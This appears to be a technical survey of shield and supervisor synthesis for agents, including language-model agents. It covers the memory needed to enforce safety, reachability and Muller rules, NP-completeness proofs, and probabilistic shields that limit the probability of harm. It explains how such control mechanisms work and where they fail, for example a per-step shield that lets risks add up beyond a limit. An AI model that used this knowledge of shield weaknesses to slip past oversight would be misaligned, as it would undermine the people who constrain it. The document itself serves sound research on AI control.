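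The smaller supervisors save some storage, but Su and Wonham emphasise that people can understand them. If a synthesis program returns no supervisor, the designer knows that the model or the rule is wrong, but if it returns one, the designer still has to check whether the model and the rule express what was intended. This is easy to check for the tank because its reduced supervisor has only two states.

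### When the shield observes the plant state

Tsitsiklis's supervisor would need no memory if it could observe the plant state, since that alone determines what to disable. A small change to the plant makes the colouring argument work for a shield that does observe it:

1. The opponent picks a vertex *i* of the graph. The event is *i*, and the plant moves to a state for that vertex.
2. The opponent picks an edge at *i*. The event names the edge, and the plant moves to a state for that edge, whichever end it came from.
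3. The agent names one end of the edge, and only harmless events follow. The rule forbids the agent to name *i*.

In the state for an edge, what the shield should allow depends on the end at which the run began. A chromatic memory with *K* states can distinguish the two ends of every edge if and only if the graph has a *K*-colouring. Given a colouring, the memory stores the colour of the first vertex and ignores the edge event. Without one, two neighbouring vertices must lead to the same memory state, and the event for the edge between them updates that state identically in both runs. The shield then allows the same answers in both runs and is wrong in at least one. Because 3-colouring is NP-complete, deciding whether three chromatic memory states are enough for the most permissive shield in a given plant is also NP-complete.

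A plant-specific memory needs only two states here. It can number the two ends of every edge and store the right number on the transition into the edge's state. More generally, the smallest plant-specific memory for the most permissive shield is easy to compute. If two histories lead to the same plant state and the shield must allow the same actions after both, the same transitions can follow. The partly defined behaviour that makes supervisor reduction hard therefore cannot arise, and "must allow the same actions from now on" is a transitive relation. Minimisation can use this relation to sort the histories at each plant state into groups, and the memory needs as many states as the largest number of groups at any one plant state. For the valve without the tank, there are three groups when the valve is open and one when it is closed, which gives the three states found earlier.

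### A safe shield for one plant

A designer may also be willing to block some harmless behaviour, either to save memory or to reduce calls to a language model. A language-model agent often tries again after a refusal, and each attempt requires another call. Gu and Zhu show that the most permissive supervisor can cause arbitrarily many more such calls than a stricter one. In their release example, the agent can run the tests and the security scan in either order, and an illustrative agent may request deployment too early, but only after running the tests. Forcing the scan to come first reduces the expected number of refusals if the probability of a premature request is above 43/60. They also prove that a supervisor with additional memory cannot do better when the agent's behaviour depends only on the current plant state.

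Finding the smallest memory for a safe shield in a given plant is hard, and so is deciding whether the shield needs any memory at all. The proof uses the satisfiability problem. A formula consists of clauses such as (*x* or not *y* or *z*), whose literals are variables or their negations. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of truth values makes at least one literal true in every clause. Deciding this is NP-complete, even if no clause has more than three literals.

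For a given formula, the plant works as follows:

1. The opponent picks a clause, and the plant moves to a state for that clause.
2. The agent picks a literal from the clause. The event is "positive" for a variable and "negative" for a negated one. The plant moves to a state for the variable, which is the same in both cases.
3. The agent picks "true" or "false", and only harmless events follow.

The rule requires "true" immediately after "positive" and "false" immediately after "negative". A shield with two memory states is always enough, because it can store the sign of the literal. A shield without memory has to allow the same truth values at a variable's state every time.

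If the formula is satisfiable, a memoryless shield can use a satisfying assignment. At each clause, it allows only the literals that are true under the assignment, and at each variable, only the assigned value. Every clause has a true literal, so the agent always has an action, and the value it picks always agrees with the literal it picked.

Conversely, suppose a memoryless shield is safe. It allows at least one literal in every clause, and it can allow only the value that makes the literal true at the variable of each allowed literal. Each variable that the agent can reach therefore has a single allowed value. These values, with any choice for the remaining variables, make at least one literal true in every clause. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when a memoryless safe shield exists.

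A small example has the clauses (*x* or *y*), (not *x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*), which are all true if both variables are true. The memoryless shield allows only "true" at both variables. It allows either literal in the first clause, *y* in the second and *x* in the third. Adding the clause (not *x* or not *y*) makes the formula unsatisfiable, because each of the four assignments now fails one clause. The shield then needs a second memory state.

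The rule is the same for every formula, and its automaton has only three states besides the violation state. By the theorem on chains, two chromatic memory states are enough in every plant. The complexity therefore comes entirely from the plant. By the antichain theorem of Colcombet and colleagues, some plant requires two memory states, but deciding whether one is enough for a given plant is NP-complete. Since a memory with one state never changes, the problem is NP-complete for both chromatic and plant-specific memory.

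Researchers have proved close equivalents for games with imperfect information, in which a player sees only part of the current state. A memoryless shield is such a player, because it sees the plant state but not the state of the rule's automaton. *Quantitative Synthesis for Concurrent Programs* (Černý, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2011) proves that deciding whether such a player has a memoryless safe strategy is NP-complete, also by a reduction from satisfiability. The paper applies this to multithreaded programs in which the programmer has left some choices open, such as which lock to take. The finished program must make the same choice each time a thread reaches a given line, so it corresponds to a memoryless strategy.

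*Playing Against Opponents With Limited Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2020) uses a different game for the same purpose. The game goes through the clauses one by one, and for each clause the player gives every variable a value in turn. The player has no memory and cannot see which clause the game has reached, so it gives the same values every time. It stays safe exactly when these values satisfy the whole formula. The problem remains NP-complete if the player has a limited number of memory states instead of one.

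In these games, a player with imperfect information may need far more memory than a shield does. Raju and colleagues construct games of size *n* in which the player needs on the order of √*n* bits, so the number of memory states grows exponentially with √*n*. A shield reads every event, so the rule's automaton is always enough memory.

Some work on small strategies counts table entries instead of memory states. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) studies the problem of finding a winning strategy that specifies a move in as few states as possible, in a game where the player sees the full state and needs no memory. This problem is also NP-complete, again by reduction from satisfiability. Neider and colleagues mention a similar result for strategies that visit few states, which is proved by reduction from vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of vertices that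 touches every edge of a graph. Finding the smallest table of actions can therefore be hard even for a shield with no memory.

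## Rules that require something to happen

The specifications so far forbid event sequences. A designer may instead want to require something, for example that an agent eventually files a report. Such a rule is a regular reachability objective if a finite automaton can recognise the finite event sequences that fulfil it. A run satisfies the rule if it begins with one of these sequences. The automaton has a "done" state in place of a violation state, and never leaves it because every continuation is acceptable once the rule is fulfilled. The opponent in a safety game also has a reachability objective, since it wins if a violation eventually happens.

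Unlike a safety rule, a reachability rule can be broken without being broken at any particular moment, because an agent that has not yet filed its report may still file it later.

### Why no shield is the most permissive

Some rules that require something to happen have no most permissive shield. Suppose a plant has one state, the agent can always choose "wait" or "finish", and the rule requires at least one "finish". For every number *n*, a shield can enforce the rule by allowing up to *n* waits and then blocking "wait" until the agent chooses "finish". A most permissive shield would have to allow every run that any of these shields allows, so it could never block "wait". The agent could then wait forever, which would break the rule.

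The construction used for the water tank fails here for the same reason. It blocks an action only if the agent could no longer guarantee success afterwards. The agent can still finish after any number of waits, so the construction never blocks waiting. Staying in the winning region forever is enough to satisfy a safety rule, but not a reachability rule.

Allowing longer delays also takes more memory. In this plant, a shield that allows up to *n* waits needs at least *n* + 1 memory states, because after each number of waits from 0 to *n* it allows a different number of further waits. There is no largest *n*, so a designer can always make the shield more permissive by adding memory.

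A deadline avoids the problem by turning the rule into a safety rule. "Finish within the first *n* + 1 events" has *n* + 2 non-empty residuals, one for each number of waits from 0 to *n* and one for runs that have finished, so its most permissive shield needs *n* + 2 memory states. The residuals form a chain, so a shield that only has to meet the deadline needs one memory state.

A long enough deadline does not rule out any achievable task. In *Generalised Reachability Games*, Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) study agents that must visit each of *k* target sets of plant states, in any order. They observe that if an agent can guarantee this in a plant with |*V*| states, it can do so within *k*·|*V*| steps.

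Without a deadline, a designer can still ask how much memory a strategy needs to guarantee success. As before, a chromatic memory suffices if every plant has a single strategy based on it that succeeds from every starting state where the agent can guarantee success.

### Why comparable residuals are not enough

For safety rules, a chromatic memory suffices if the residuals that can occur with each memory state form a chain. Bouyer and colleagues show with a small example that this condition is not enough for reachability rules. The events are *a* and *b*, and the agent must produce an *a* and later a *b*. If *a* stands for reading the file and *b* for sending a message, this requirement is the exact opposite of the read/send rule.

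The rule has three residuals. At first, the acceptable continuations are those with a *b* somewhere after an *a*. After an *a*, they are those that contain a *b*, and after a later *b*, every continuation is acceptable. These residuals form a chain, as they do for the read/send rule, where a safe shield needs only one memory state. But in a plant with one state where the agent can always choose *a* or *b*, a strategy without memory always makes the same choice, so it produces only *a*'s or only *b*'s and fails. With two memory states, the agent can produce *a* first and then *b*.

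The strategy for safety rules acts as if the history had left the smallest winnable residual. Here that is the initial residual, so the agent produces an *a*. With only one memory state, the strategy's memory is the same after the *a* as before it, so the agent keeps producing *a* forever. Assuming the smallest winnable residual only makes the strategy less permissive in a safety game, but in a reachability game it can make the agent repeat a step it has already completed.

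### Progress consistency

Bouyer and colleagues therefore add a second condition, progress consistency. Take any memory state *m*, any history *w*₁ that leads the memory to *m*, and any event sequence *w*₂ that leads it from *m* back to *m*. The condition is

if *w*₁⁻¹*W* ⊊ (*w*₁*w*₂)⁻¹*W*, then *w*₁*w*₂*w*₂*w*₂… ∈ *W*.

If a loop on one memory state improves the agent's position, repeating the loop forever must fulfil the rule. The one-state memory in the example fails this test because the event *a* is a loop that enlarges the residual, but *aaa*… never contains a *b*. A memory that changes state at the first *a* passes, because any loop that makes progress in its second state contains a *b* and so completes the task.

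A plant without an opponent shows that the condition is necessary. Suppose *w*₂ improves the position but repeating it forever fails. Then some continuation *x* is acceptable after *w*₁*w*₂ but not after *w*₁. In the plant, *w*₁ leads to a state *p*, where the agent can go round a loop that produces *w*₂ or leave by an exit that produces *x*. The agent succeeds if it goes round once and then leaves. But its memory state is the same on every visit to *p*, so it either leaves at once or never leaves, and both choices fail.

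Safety rules always satisfy this condition, even with one memory state. If reading *w*₂ once enlarges the residual, reading it again cannot shrink it, because a residual that contains another still contains it after the same events follow both. The residual therefore never becomes empty, and the repeated loop is safe.

Bouyer and colleagues prove that a finite chromatic memory suffices for a regular reachability objective if and only if it satisfies both the chain condition and progress consistency. To show that the two conditions are enough, they construct a strategy as follows:

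1. For each plant state and memory state, find the smallest residual in the chain from which the agent can guarantee success. This is the assumed residual.
2. Among the strategies that succeed from the assumed residual, pick one with the smallest worst-case number of remaining steps, and take its first action.

As in the safety proof, the true residual always contains the assumed one. After each event there are two possibilities. Either the new assumed residual is exactly what remains of the old one, and the number of remaining steps falls, or it is strictly smaller, and the countdown may restart at a higher number. A countdown cannot fall forever, so a run that never succeeds must contain infinitely many restarts. (In infinite plants the countdown uses ordinal numbers, which cannot fall forever either.)

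The proof then derives a contradiction. There are finitely many combinations of memory state, true residual and assumed residual, so some combination recurs infinitely often, and some stretch of the run between two of its occurrences contains a restart. Reading this stretch cyclically from just after the restart gives a loop on one memory state that enlarges the assumed residual. By progress consistency, repeating this loop leads to success. Repeating the original stretch must then also lead to success from the assumed residual, and hence from the true one. But the stretch begins and ends with the same true residual, in which the task is not done, so repeating it never completes the task.

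### A memory that does not record when the task is done

Another example from Bouyer and colleagues requires the events *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* to occur in this order, with any other events allowed in between. The smallest automaton has six states, one for each number of completed steps from zero to five. A passive monitor needs all six to report when the task is done. Two memory states are enough for the agent. They record only whether the last event was *a* or *b*, and the memory starts in the state for *b*.

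The six residuals form a chain, because every completed step makes more continuations acceptable. To check progress consistency, suppose the last event was *b*. If the task is unfinished, it needs an *a* next. A loop that makes progress must therefore contain an *a*, and it also contains a *b*, because it ends in the state for *b*. Repeating the loop forever alternates between *a* and *b* infinitely often, which completes the task. The same argument works with *a* and *b* exchanged. One memory state is not enough, because *a* alone makes progress but *aaa*… fails.

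For example, suppose the agent can go round a loop that produces *ab* or leave by an exit that produces *a* forever. An agent that counts can go round twice and then leave. An agent with the two-state memory doesn't record its progress, so it goes round forever, but both agents complete the task at the third *a*. Nothing that happens afterwards can undo a completed task. The same two states would be enough for an alternation of a thousand events.

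### Finding the smallest memory is again NP-complete

Bouyer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether *k* chromatic memory states suffice for a reachability objective is NP-complete. The proof uses the same reduction from Hamiltonian cycles, with "done" in place of the violation state. In the automata this reduction produces, any progress completes the task immediately, so progress consistency always holds and only the chain condition matters.

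To show that the problem is in NP, the proof needs one more step than for safety rules: a polynomial-time test of progress consistency. The definition covers infinitely many histories and loops, but a memory fails it exactly when there are a memory state *m* and two automaton states *q*₁ and *q*₂ such that

- the residual of *q*₁ lies strictly inside that of *q*₂, and *q*₂ is not "done";
- some history leads to *m* and *q*₁ together;
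- some event sequence leads the memory from *m* back to *m*, and the automaton both from *q*₁ to *q*₂ and from *q*₂ back to *q*₂.

Such a sequence makes progress once and then gets stuck. Conversely, if repeating some loop makes progress but never completes the task, the residual must stop growing after finitely many rounds, and the last round where it grows gives *q*₁ and *q*₂. A computer can check every combination of *m*, *q*₁ and *q*₂ by testing whether certain finite automata accept a common sequence.

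Bouyer and colleagues leave open whether progress consistency is also hard to achieve on its own. If it is, finding the smallest memory could be hard even for reachability rules whose residuals form a single chain, a case in which the corresponding safety problem is trivial.

### Several tasks at once

Bose and colleagues prove that an agent that must visit *k* target sets may need 2ᵏ − 1 memory states, one for each combination of visited targets except the full one. The opponent, who only has to keep one target unvisited, never needs more states than there are ways to choose half the targets, rounded down. For ten targets, this is 1,023 states for the agent and 252 for the opponent. When at least one of ten events must never occur, the most permissive shield also needs 1,023 states and the safe shield 252, but the agent needs 1,023 just to succeed.

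With two tasks, *a* and *b*, the conditions for chromatic memory require three states. The memory must leave its initial state after an *a*, because *a* makes progress but repeating it never produces a *b*. It must also do so after a *b*, for the same reason with the tasks swapped. Finally, it must distinguish these two histories, because their residuals are incomparable.

The opponent's memory also matters for deciding whether the agent can guarantee all its tasks in a given plant. Bose and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete even if every target set has at most three plant states. PSPACE contains NP and probably much more. The problem takes polynomial time if each target set has one state, and its complexity is open for two. If some fixed number of memory states always sufficed for the opponent in the two-state case, that case would probably be easier than PSPACE-complete.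 Researchers had suggested that four would suffice.

Neider (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Adam's Memory in Generalized Reachability Games*, refutes this with two games, found with computer help. The opponent needs five states in one and six in the other. The bounds hold for both kinds of memory, but a larger fixed number could still suffice. Neider also refutes a conjecture that two states suffice if the plant has no cycles apart from its final states. In the counterexample, the agent first takes one of three paths, which visit targets 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4. It then leads the opponent to one of two decisions. The right choice at one depends on whether the agent has visited target 4, and at the other on whether it has visited target 2. For any two paths, the right choice differs at one of the decisions, so the opponent must remember which path the agent took.

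### Events that must keep occurring

Some rules require events to recur forever. For example, a patrol robot may have to visit both sites *a* and *b* infinitely often. No finite history fulfils or violates this rule, so all histories have the same residual. A one-state memory therefore trivially meets both conditions above. Yet if the robot can choose between *a* and *b* at every step, it needs two states to alternate between them. Bouyer and colleagues use this rule to show that their conditions do not extend beyond safety and reachability.

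The patrol rule is a Muller condition. A Muller condition lists sets of events, and a run satisfies it if the set of events that occur infinitely often is on the list. Casares proves that the smallest chromatic memory for a Muller condition has exactly as many states as the smallest deterministic Rabin automaton that recognises it. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (*E*, *F*) of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, some transition in *E* occurs infinitely often and every transition in *F* occurs only finitely often.

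The automaton is enough memory because combining it with the plant gives a game with a Rabin condition, and by a classical result the agent needs no further memory in such a game. To prove the converse, that any sufficient memory gives a Rabin automaton of the same size, Casares uses a test for whether an automaton's transitions can carry a Rabin condition for a given rule. They can exactly when any two rejecting cycles that share a state are also rejecting when combined. Suppose a memory fails this test at a state *m*. Then there is a plant in which the agent, with its memory in *m*, repeatedly chooses between the events of the two cycles. It could succeed by alternating, but both cycles lead back to *m*, so it makes the same choice every time and fails. A sufficient memory therefore always passes the test.

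Casares uses this equality to prove that the chromatic problem is NP-complete, by reduction from graph colouring. The events are the vertices of a graph, and the rule requires that exactly two vertices occur infinitely often and that an edge joins them. The memory needs as many states as the graph needs colours. If the graph has a colouring, storing the colour of the latest vertex is enough. Conversely, repeating any one vertex forever takes the automaton round a rejecting cycle. The cycles of two neighbours cannot share a state, because together they are accepting, so choosing one state from each vertex's cycle as its colour gives a colouring.

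For plant-specific memory, the polynomial-time method mentioned earlier uses the Zielonka tree of the condition, whose root is the set of all events. The children of a set are its largest subsets with the opposite verdict, so below a set that is on the list come the largest subsets that are not, and the reverse. The number of memory states follows from the leaves upwards:

- a leaf counts 1;
- a set that is on the list counts the sum of its children;
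- a set that is not on the list counts the maximum of its children.

For the patrol rule with only the events *a* and *b*, the root {*a*, *b*} is on the list and its leaves are {*a*} and {*b*}, so the answer is 1 + 1 = 2. The calculation takes time linear in the size of the tree. The chromatic problem remains NP-complete even if the input is the tree.

The calculation assumes that some steps of the plant may produce no event. Casares shows that this assumption can greatly increase the memory needed. If at least two of *n* events must occur infinitely often, the tree gives *n* memory states, but two are enough if every step produces an event. The chromatic memory for a Muller condition is the same with or without the assumption.

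### How far the two kinds of memory can differ

The two kinds of memory differ by one state for the four-event rule, but the gap can be much larger for other Muller conditions. Casares considers the rule that exactly two of *n* events occur infinitely often, for *n* ≥ 3. The root of its Zielonka tree is not on the list, its children are the pairs of events, and each pair has two single events below it. Each pair counts 2, and so does the root, so two plant-specific states suffice. In the colouring reduction, this rule corresponds to a graph in which all *n* vertices are neighbours of each other. The graph needs *n* colours, so the chromatic memory needs *n* states.

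Casares, Colcombet and Lehtinen (2022) prove in *On the size of good-for-games Rabin automata* that the gap between plant-specific and chromatic memory can be exponential. They show that the plant-specific memory for a Muller condition equals the size of a smallest good-for-games Rabin automaton for that condition. This is a nondeterministic automaton whose choices depend only on the events read so far, and it can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent deterministic automaton. In their examples with *n* events, the plant-specific memory grows linearly with *n* and the chromatic memory grows exponentially.

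Both numbers are finite for every ω-regular rule. Kozachinskiy (2022), in *Infinite separation between general and chromatic memory*, constructs a rule with five events that is not ω-regular. Two plant-specific states are enough to enforce it in every finite plant, but no fixed number of chromatic states is enough for all such plants. This is consistent with the bound that Vandenhove cites for a single plant, because that bound grows with the plant. Kozachinskiy leaves open whether a safety rule with finitely many events can have such an infinite gap. Such a rule could not be regular, because a regular rule's automaton always provides enough chromatic memory.

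### Both kinds of memory for all ω-regular rules

Until 2025, researchers did not know whether any algorithm could compute the plant-specific memory of every ω-regular rule. Casares and Ohlmann point out that the question was open even for regular reachability objectives. The problem is hard because the definition refers to every possible plant, so testing plants one by one never proves that a memory suffices.

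Casares and Ohlmann solve the problem for rules given by a deterministic parity automaton. Such an automaton has a number on each transition and accepts a run if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Suppose it has *n* states. They prove that *k* memory states suffice if and only if another deterministic automaton, with at most *kn* states, recognises the same rule and has two further properties:

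- Its states fall into *k* groups, one for each memory state.
- Extra transitions that read no event can rank the states within each group from better to worse, without changing which runs the automaton accepts.

The ranking serves the same purpose as chains of residuals do for safety rules. For chromatic memory, each event must also take all the states in a group to the same group, as in the closure condition for monotone decompositions. A computer can check a proposed automaton and its extra transitions in polynomial time, so both problems are in NP. The proof also shows that an ω-regular rule needs no more memory in infinite plants than in finite ones.

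Suppose that, for one of two ω-regular rules, adding events at the start of an acceptable run never makes it unacceptable. If *k*₁ plant-specific memory states suffice for one rule and *k*₂ for the other, then *k*₁*k*₂ suffice for the rule that the run satisfy at least one of them. No similar bound holds if the run must satisfy both. For example, visiting a single target takes one memory state, but visiting all of *k* targets can take 2ᵏ − 1.

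For safety and reachability rules, plants without an opponent determine how much chromatic memory is necessary. Casares and Ohlmann show that such plants don't always determine how much plant-specific memory is necessary. For example, if a rule requires at least two of *n* events to occur infinitely often and some steps may produce no event, two memory states are enough in every plant without an opponent, but some plants with an opponent require *n*. It is an open question whether plants without an opponent always determine how much chromatic memory an ω-regular rule needs.

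The exact difficulty of computing plant-specific memory for ω-regular rules is also open. Nobody has proved the problem NP-hard or found a polynomial-time algorithm, even for reachability objectives.

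## Random environments and limits on the probability of harm

In a Markov decision process, the outcome of each action is random, with known probabilities, instead of chosen by an opponent. The water tank construction ignored such probabilities and treated every possible outcome as a move by the opponent. Whether this gives the right shield depends on how much risk the designer accepts.

### Safety with probability one

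Suppose a safety rule must hold with probability one in a finite Markov decision process. If a strategy allows a run that violates the rule, the violation happens after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the strategy breaks the rule with positive probability. A strategy is therefore safe with probability one exactly when it is safe against an opponent who can pick any possible outcome. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) likewise state in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that if the limit on the probability of harm is zero, the classical shield is both safe and most permissive.

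The earlier upper and lower bounds on memory also hold in random environments. Any memory that suffices against an opponent also suffices against a random environment. The lower bounds still hold because replacing the opponent in their plants with a die gives positive probability to every run the opponent could choose. The NP-completeness results for safe shields also still hold.

The equivalence fails for rules that require something to happen. Suppose an agent has to toss a coin until it lands heads. An opponent who controls the coin can choose tails forever, but a random coin eventually lands heads with probability one. An endless run of tails is still possible, but no finite part of it breaks the rule, so the argument about finite products does not apply.

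### When some risk is unavoidable

In many plants no strategy is safe with probability one, and the best an agent can do is maximise the probability of safety. For the read/send rule, this changes the memory it needs. Suppose chance first produces *i* or *r* with equal probability, and both events lead to the same plant state. The agent then chooses between two actions:

- After action A, only harmless events follow with probability 0.5. Otherwise the plant itself produces a read and then a message.
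- Action B sends one message. After that, only harmless events follow with probability 0.9, and otherwise the plant produces a read and another message.

| History | Probability of safety with A | Probability of safety with B |
|---|---|---|
| *i* | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| *r* | 0.5 | 0 |

The best strategy chooses B after *i* and A after *r*, and stays safe with probability 0.7. It needs two memory states, because an agent with only one has to treat both histories alike. With one state, the probability of staying safe is 0.5 if the agent always chooses A, 0.45 if it always chooses B, and a value in between if it chooses at random.

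Against an opponent, a shield needs only one memory state for this rule in any plant, because the rule's residuals form a chain. The theorem covers this plant only because the opponent could force a violation after either action, so the definition of a safe shield places no requirement on the shield here.

The proof for chains relies on the fact that a strategy that wins from a smaller residual also wins from a larger one. Similarly, in a random environment, each action is at least as safe after *i* as after *r*. This is enough in a game, where any winning strategy is optimal. With chance, however, the best action after *r* may be far from optimal after *i*. An agent that acts as if it had already read the file chooses A, which lowers its probability of safety after *i* from 0.9 to 0.5.

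### One memory state for each undecided residual

A residual is undecided if it is neither empty nor the set of all infinite event sequences. If a regular safety rule has at least one undecided residual, the smallest chromatic memory that maximises the probability of safety in every finite Markov decision process, from every starting state, has exactly one state per undecided residual.

To show that this many states are enough, we combine the plant with the rule's automaton, as for the water tank. The agent must then minimise the probability of reaching the violation state. It can do so without further memory or random choices, by a classical theorem restated in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025). Whatever the agent does, the probability of safety is 0 once the residual is empty and 1 once every continuation is acceptable, so the memory may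 hold any value in these two cases.

Fewer states are not enough. Suppose two histories *u* and *w* with different undecided residuals lead to the same memory state. We can name them so that some continuation *x* is acceptable after *u* but not after *w*. Let *y* be a continuation that is acceptable after *w*, and *z* one that is unacceptable after *u*. Both exist because the residuals are undecided. In the plant, *u* leads from one starting state to a state *p*, and *w* leads from another starting state to *p*, where the agent has two actions:

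- Action A produces *y* or *z*, each with probability 0.5. It is safe with probability at most 0.5 after *u* and at least 0.5 after *w*.
- Action B produces *x*. It is always safe after *u* and never safe after *w*.

B is strictly better after *u*, and A is strictly better after *w*. A strategy that is in the same memory state after both histories makes the same choice, possibly a random one, so it does not achieve the best probability after at least one of them. The plant for the read/send rule is a variant of this construction.

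Tailoring the memory to the plant does not help in the worst case. Consider a plant in which one history for each undecided residual leads to *p*, and each action at *p* is a list that names A or B for every pair of these histories. The plant then picks a pair at random and carries out the agent's choice for that pair. No single list is best after more than one of these histories, so the agent has to remember which one occurred.

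For all five rules in the earlier table, the number of undecided residuals equals the memory of the most permissive shield. The two numbers differ for the ban on refunds before approval. Its most permissive shield needs two memory states, but one is enough to maximise the probability of safety because every continuation is acceptable after the approval.

Randomness can thus increase the memory an agent needs, but it also makes the smallest memory easy to find, because one can minimise the automaton instead of searching for suitable chains.

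### Published results on memory under chance

*Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues, 2021) characterises when a chromatic memory suffices for a general objective, in plants with or without chance. It gives two conditions. The first applies to a choice that the agent makes once. If two histories lead to the same memory state, the same option must be best after both. The plant that proves this condition necessary also has two histories leading to one choice. The second condition is that when a choice recurs with the same memory state, the agent gains nothing by alternating between the options.

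Chance can increase the memory an agent needs by a fixed amount or without limit. For example, suppose the agent wins if the largest number in the run is even. Without chance, it needs no memory. Now suppose a run starts with 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and the agent can then either stop or gamble on getting a 2 or a 3 with equal probability. Its best strategy is to stop after a 0 and gamble after a 1, which wins with probability 3/4, while a strategy without memory wins with probability 1/2. Remembering the largest number so far is always enough for this objective.

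In the second example, each step has a payoff, later payoffs count for less, and the agent wins if the discounted sum is at least zero. The agent needs no memory when the plant has no randomness, but with randomness, no finite chromatic memory works in every plant. Any such memory ends up in the same state after two different numbers of initial payoffs of 1. The agent then chooses between an action that wins with probability 0.5 in both cases and one that wins only after the longer sequence. As in the read/send plant, the right choice depends on how much the agent can still lose.

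Chance does not always increase the memory an objective requires. *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (2023) studies objectives based on average payoffs within a window of steps, for which the opponent of the player pursuing the objective needs no more memory than in games without chance. These objectives are prefix-independent, meaning that no finite history affects whether a run satisfies them. All histories therefore have the same residual, so the construction with *u* and *w* cannot apply.

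Results for Markov decision processes still help when chance and an opponent are both present. Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues prove that if each player, acting alone, can always play optimally with some chromatic memory that is the same in every plant, then the two memories combined are enough when they play against each other. Randour points to objectives for which both players need only finite memory when acting alone, but infinite memory against each other.

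Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues leave open how the memory an objective needs without chance relates to the memory it needs with chance. For regular safety rules, the memory needed without chance gives no bound on the memory needed with it. For example, the counter rule needs one memory state against an opponent but *N* + 1 to maximise the probability of safety.

### Why a limit on harm depends on the history

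A designer may also accept some risk to get a less restrictive shield. Heck and colleagues study shields that must keep the probability of ever reaching a bad state at or below a limit ν, whatever the agent does. This setting covers a rule about events once the rule's automaton is combined with the plant.

One of their examples has three steps. At each of the first two, the agent chooses between a careful action, which does no harm, and a risky one, which causes harm with probability 0.1. The third step causes harm with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does.

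| First action | Second action | Total probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0.1 |
| careful | risky | 0.19 |
| risky | careful | 0.19 |
| risky | risky | 0.271 |

An earlier design, the δ-shield, compares the lowest probability of harm the agent can still achieve before and after an action. It allows the action if δ times the probability after it is at most the probability before it. At both steps, the risky action raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.19. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the action both times, since 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 is less than 0.1. The shield checks each step separately and never adds up the risks, so the agent causes harm with probability 0.271, although the limit may have been 0.1.

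Now let the limit be 0.2. The agent may take either risk but not both, so it may take the risky second action only if its first action was careful. A shield that permits both plans, risky then careful and careful then risky, has to remember the first action, because the plant state and the residual at the second step are the same after either one. The residual is the same because no harm has occurred yet and the same continuations are acceptable. The automaton therefore no longer provides enough memory, as it always did for the shields in the earlier sections.

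The limit on the probability of harm applies to all possible runs together. A run that survived a risky action looks just like one that never took the risk, but the runs that did not survive have already used up part of the limit. If an agent chooses its actions at random, the shield also needs to know the probabilities it used, because they determine how much risk the agent took. Heck and colleagues therefore include these probabilities in the history.

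### No shield is both safe and most permissive

Heck and colleagues call a shield permissive if it leaves unchanged every policy that respects the limit on the probability of harm. They prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, some plants have no shield that is both safe and permissive, even if the shield remembers the whole history.

Their plant for a limit of 0.5 begins with a fair coin toss that leads to a left or a right state. In either state, the agent can choose a careful action, which never causes harm, or a risky one, which always does. A policy that is risky only on the left causes harm with probability 0.5, so a permissive shield must allow the risky action there and, by the same argument, on the right. But then it also allows a policy that is risky on both sides, which causes harm with probability 1.

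On the left, whether the risky action is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on the right, and no record of the current run contains this information. For any other limit between 0 and 1, the same contradiction follows from adding a first step that leads directly to harm or safety, or to the coin toss. With suitable probabilities for this step, the total probability of harm stays within the limit exactly when the risk after the toss is at most 0.5.

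For the read/send rule, a second memory state resolved a similar conflict between two memoryless shields. Here, more memory cannot help because the two choices occur on different runs.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since a shield sees only one run, it needs some assumption about the others. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the risk the agent has taken:

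∑ₖ Pₖ · (Qₖ − Vₖ).

Here Vₖ is the lowest probability of harm that the agent can achieve before its choice at step *k*, Qₖ is the lowest it can achieve after that choice, and Pₖ is the probability of the history up to that step. The shield allows a choice if the total, including that choice, is at most ν − V₀. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

In the three-step example with a limit of 0.2, the total may be at most 0.1. A risky first action adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield allows it. A second risky action would add 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. In the coin example, the risky action adds 0.5 on either side, exactly the maximum allowed, so the shield allows it on both.

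The pessimistic shield assumes instead that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on all other runs. It adds up how much the agent's choices have reduced the highest possible probability of harm, and allows only the safest actions until the total reduction is large enough. In the three-step example, the highest probability is 0.271, so the reduction must be at least 0.071. A careful first action reduces it by 0.081, so the shield then allows a risky second action. It blocks a risky first action, even if the agent would have been careful afterwards. In the coin example, it blocks the risky action on both sides.

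Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield is permissive but not always safe. It does guarantee that, at each moment, the choices on the current run are consistent with some policy that respects the limit. The pessimistic shield is always safe, and blocks a choice only if the choices on the current run are also consistent with some policy that exceeds the limit. Both shields can run by storing two numbers, the probability of the history and the running total. These numbers depend on the plant's probabilities, so the size of the rule's automaton does not bound how many values they can take.

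### Saturated shields

The saturated shields lie between these two. A saturated shield is safe, but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. The coin example has one for every number *p* from 0 to 1. It lets the agent take the risky action with probability at most *p* on the left and at most 1 − *p* on the right, so the total probability of harm is at most 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5. None of these shields is more permissive than another, so the designer has to decide where the agent may take its risks.

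Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but in general their proof relies on the axiom of choice and provides no algorithm. They therefore approach one step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions and going through a log of the agent's histories and choices. For each logged choice, they compute the highest probability of harm that any agent could cause if the shield also allowed that choice, and they add it only if this probability is within the limit. The order matters because a choice added early may prevent a more useful one from being added later.

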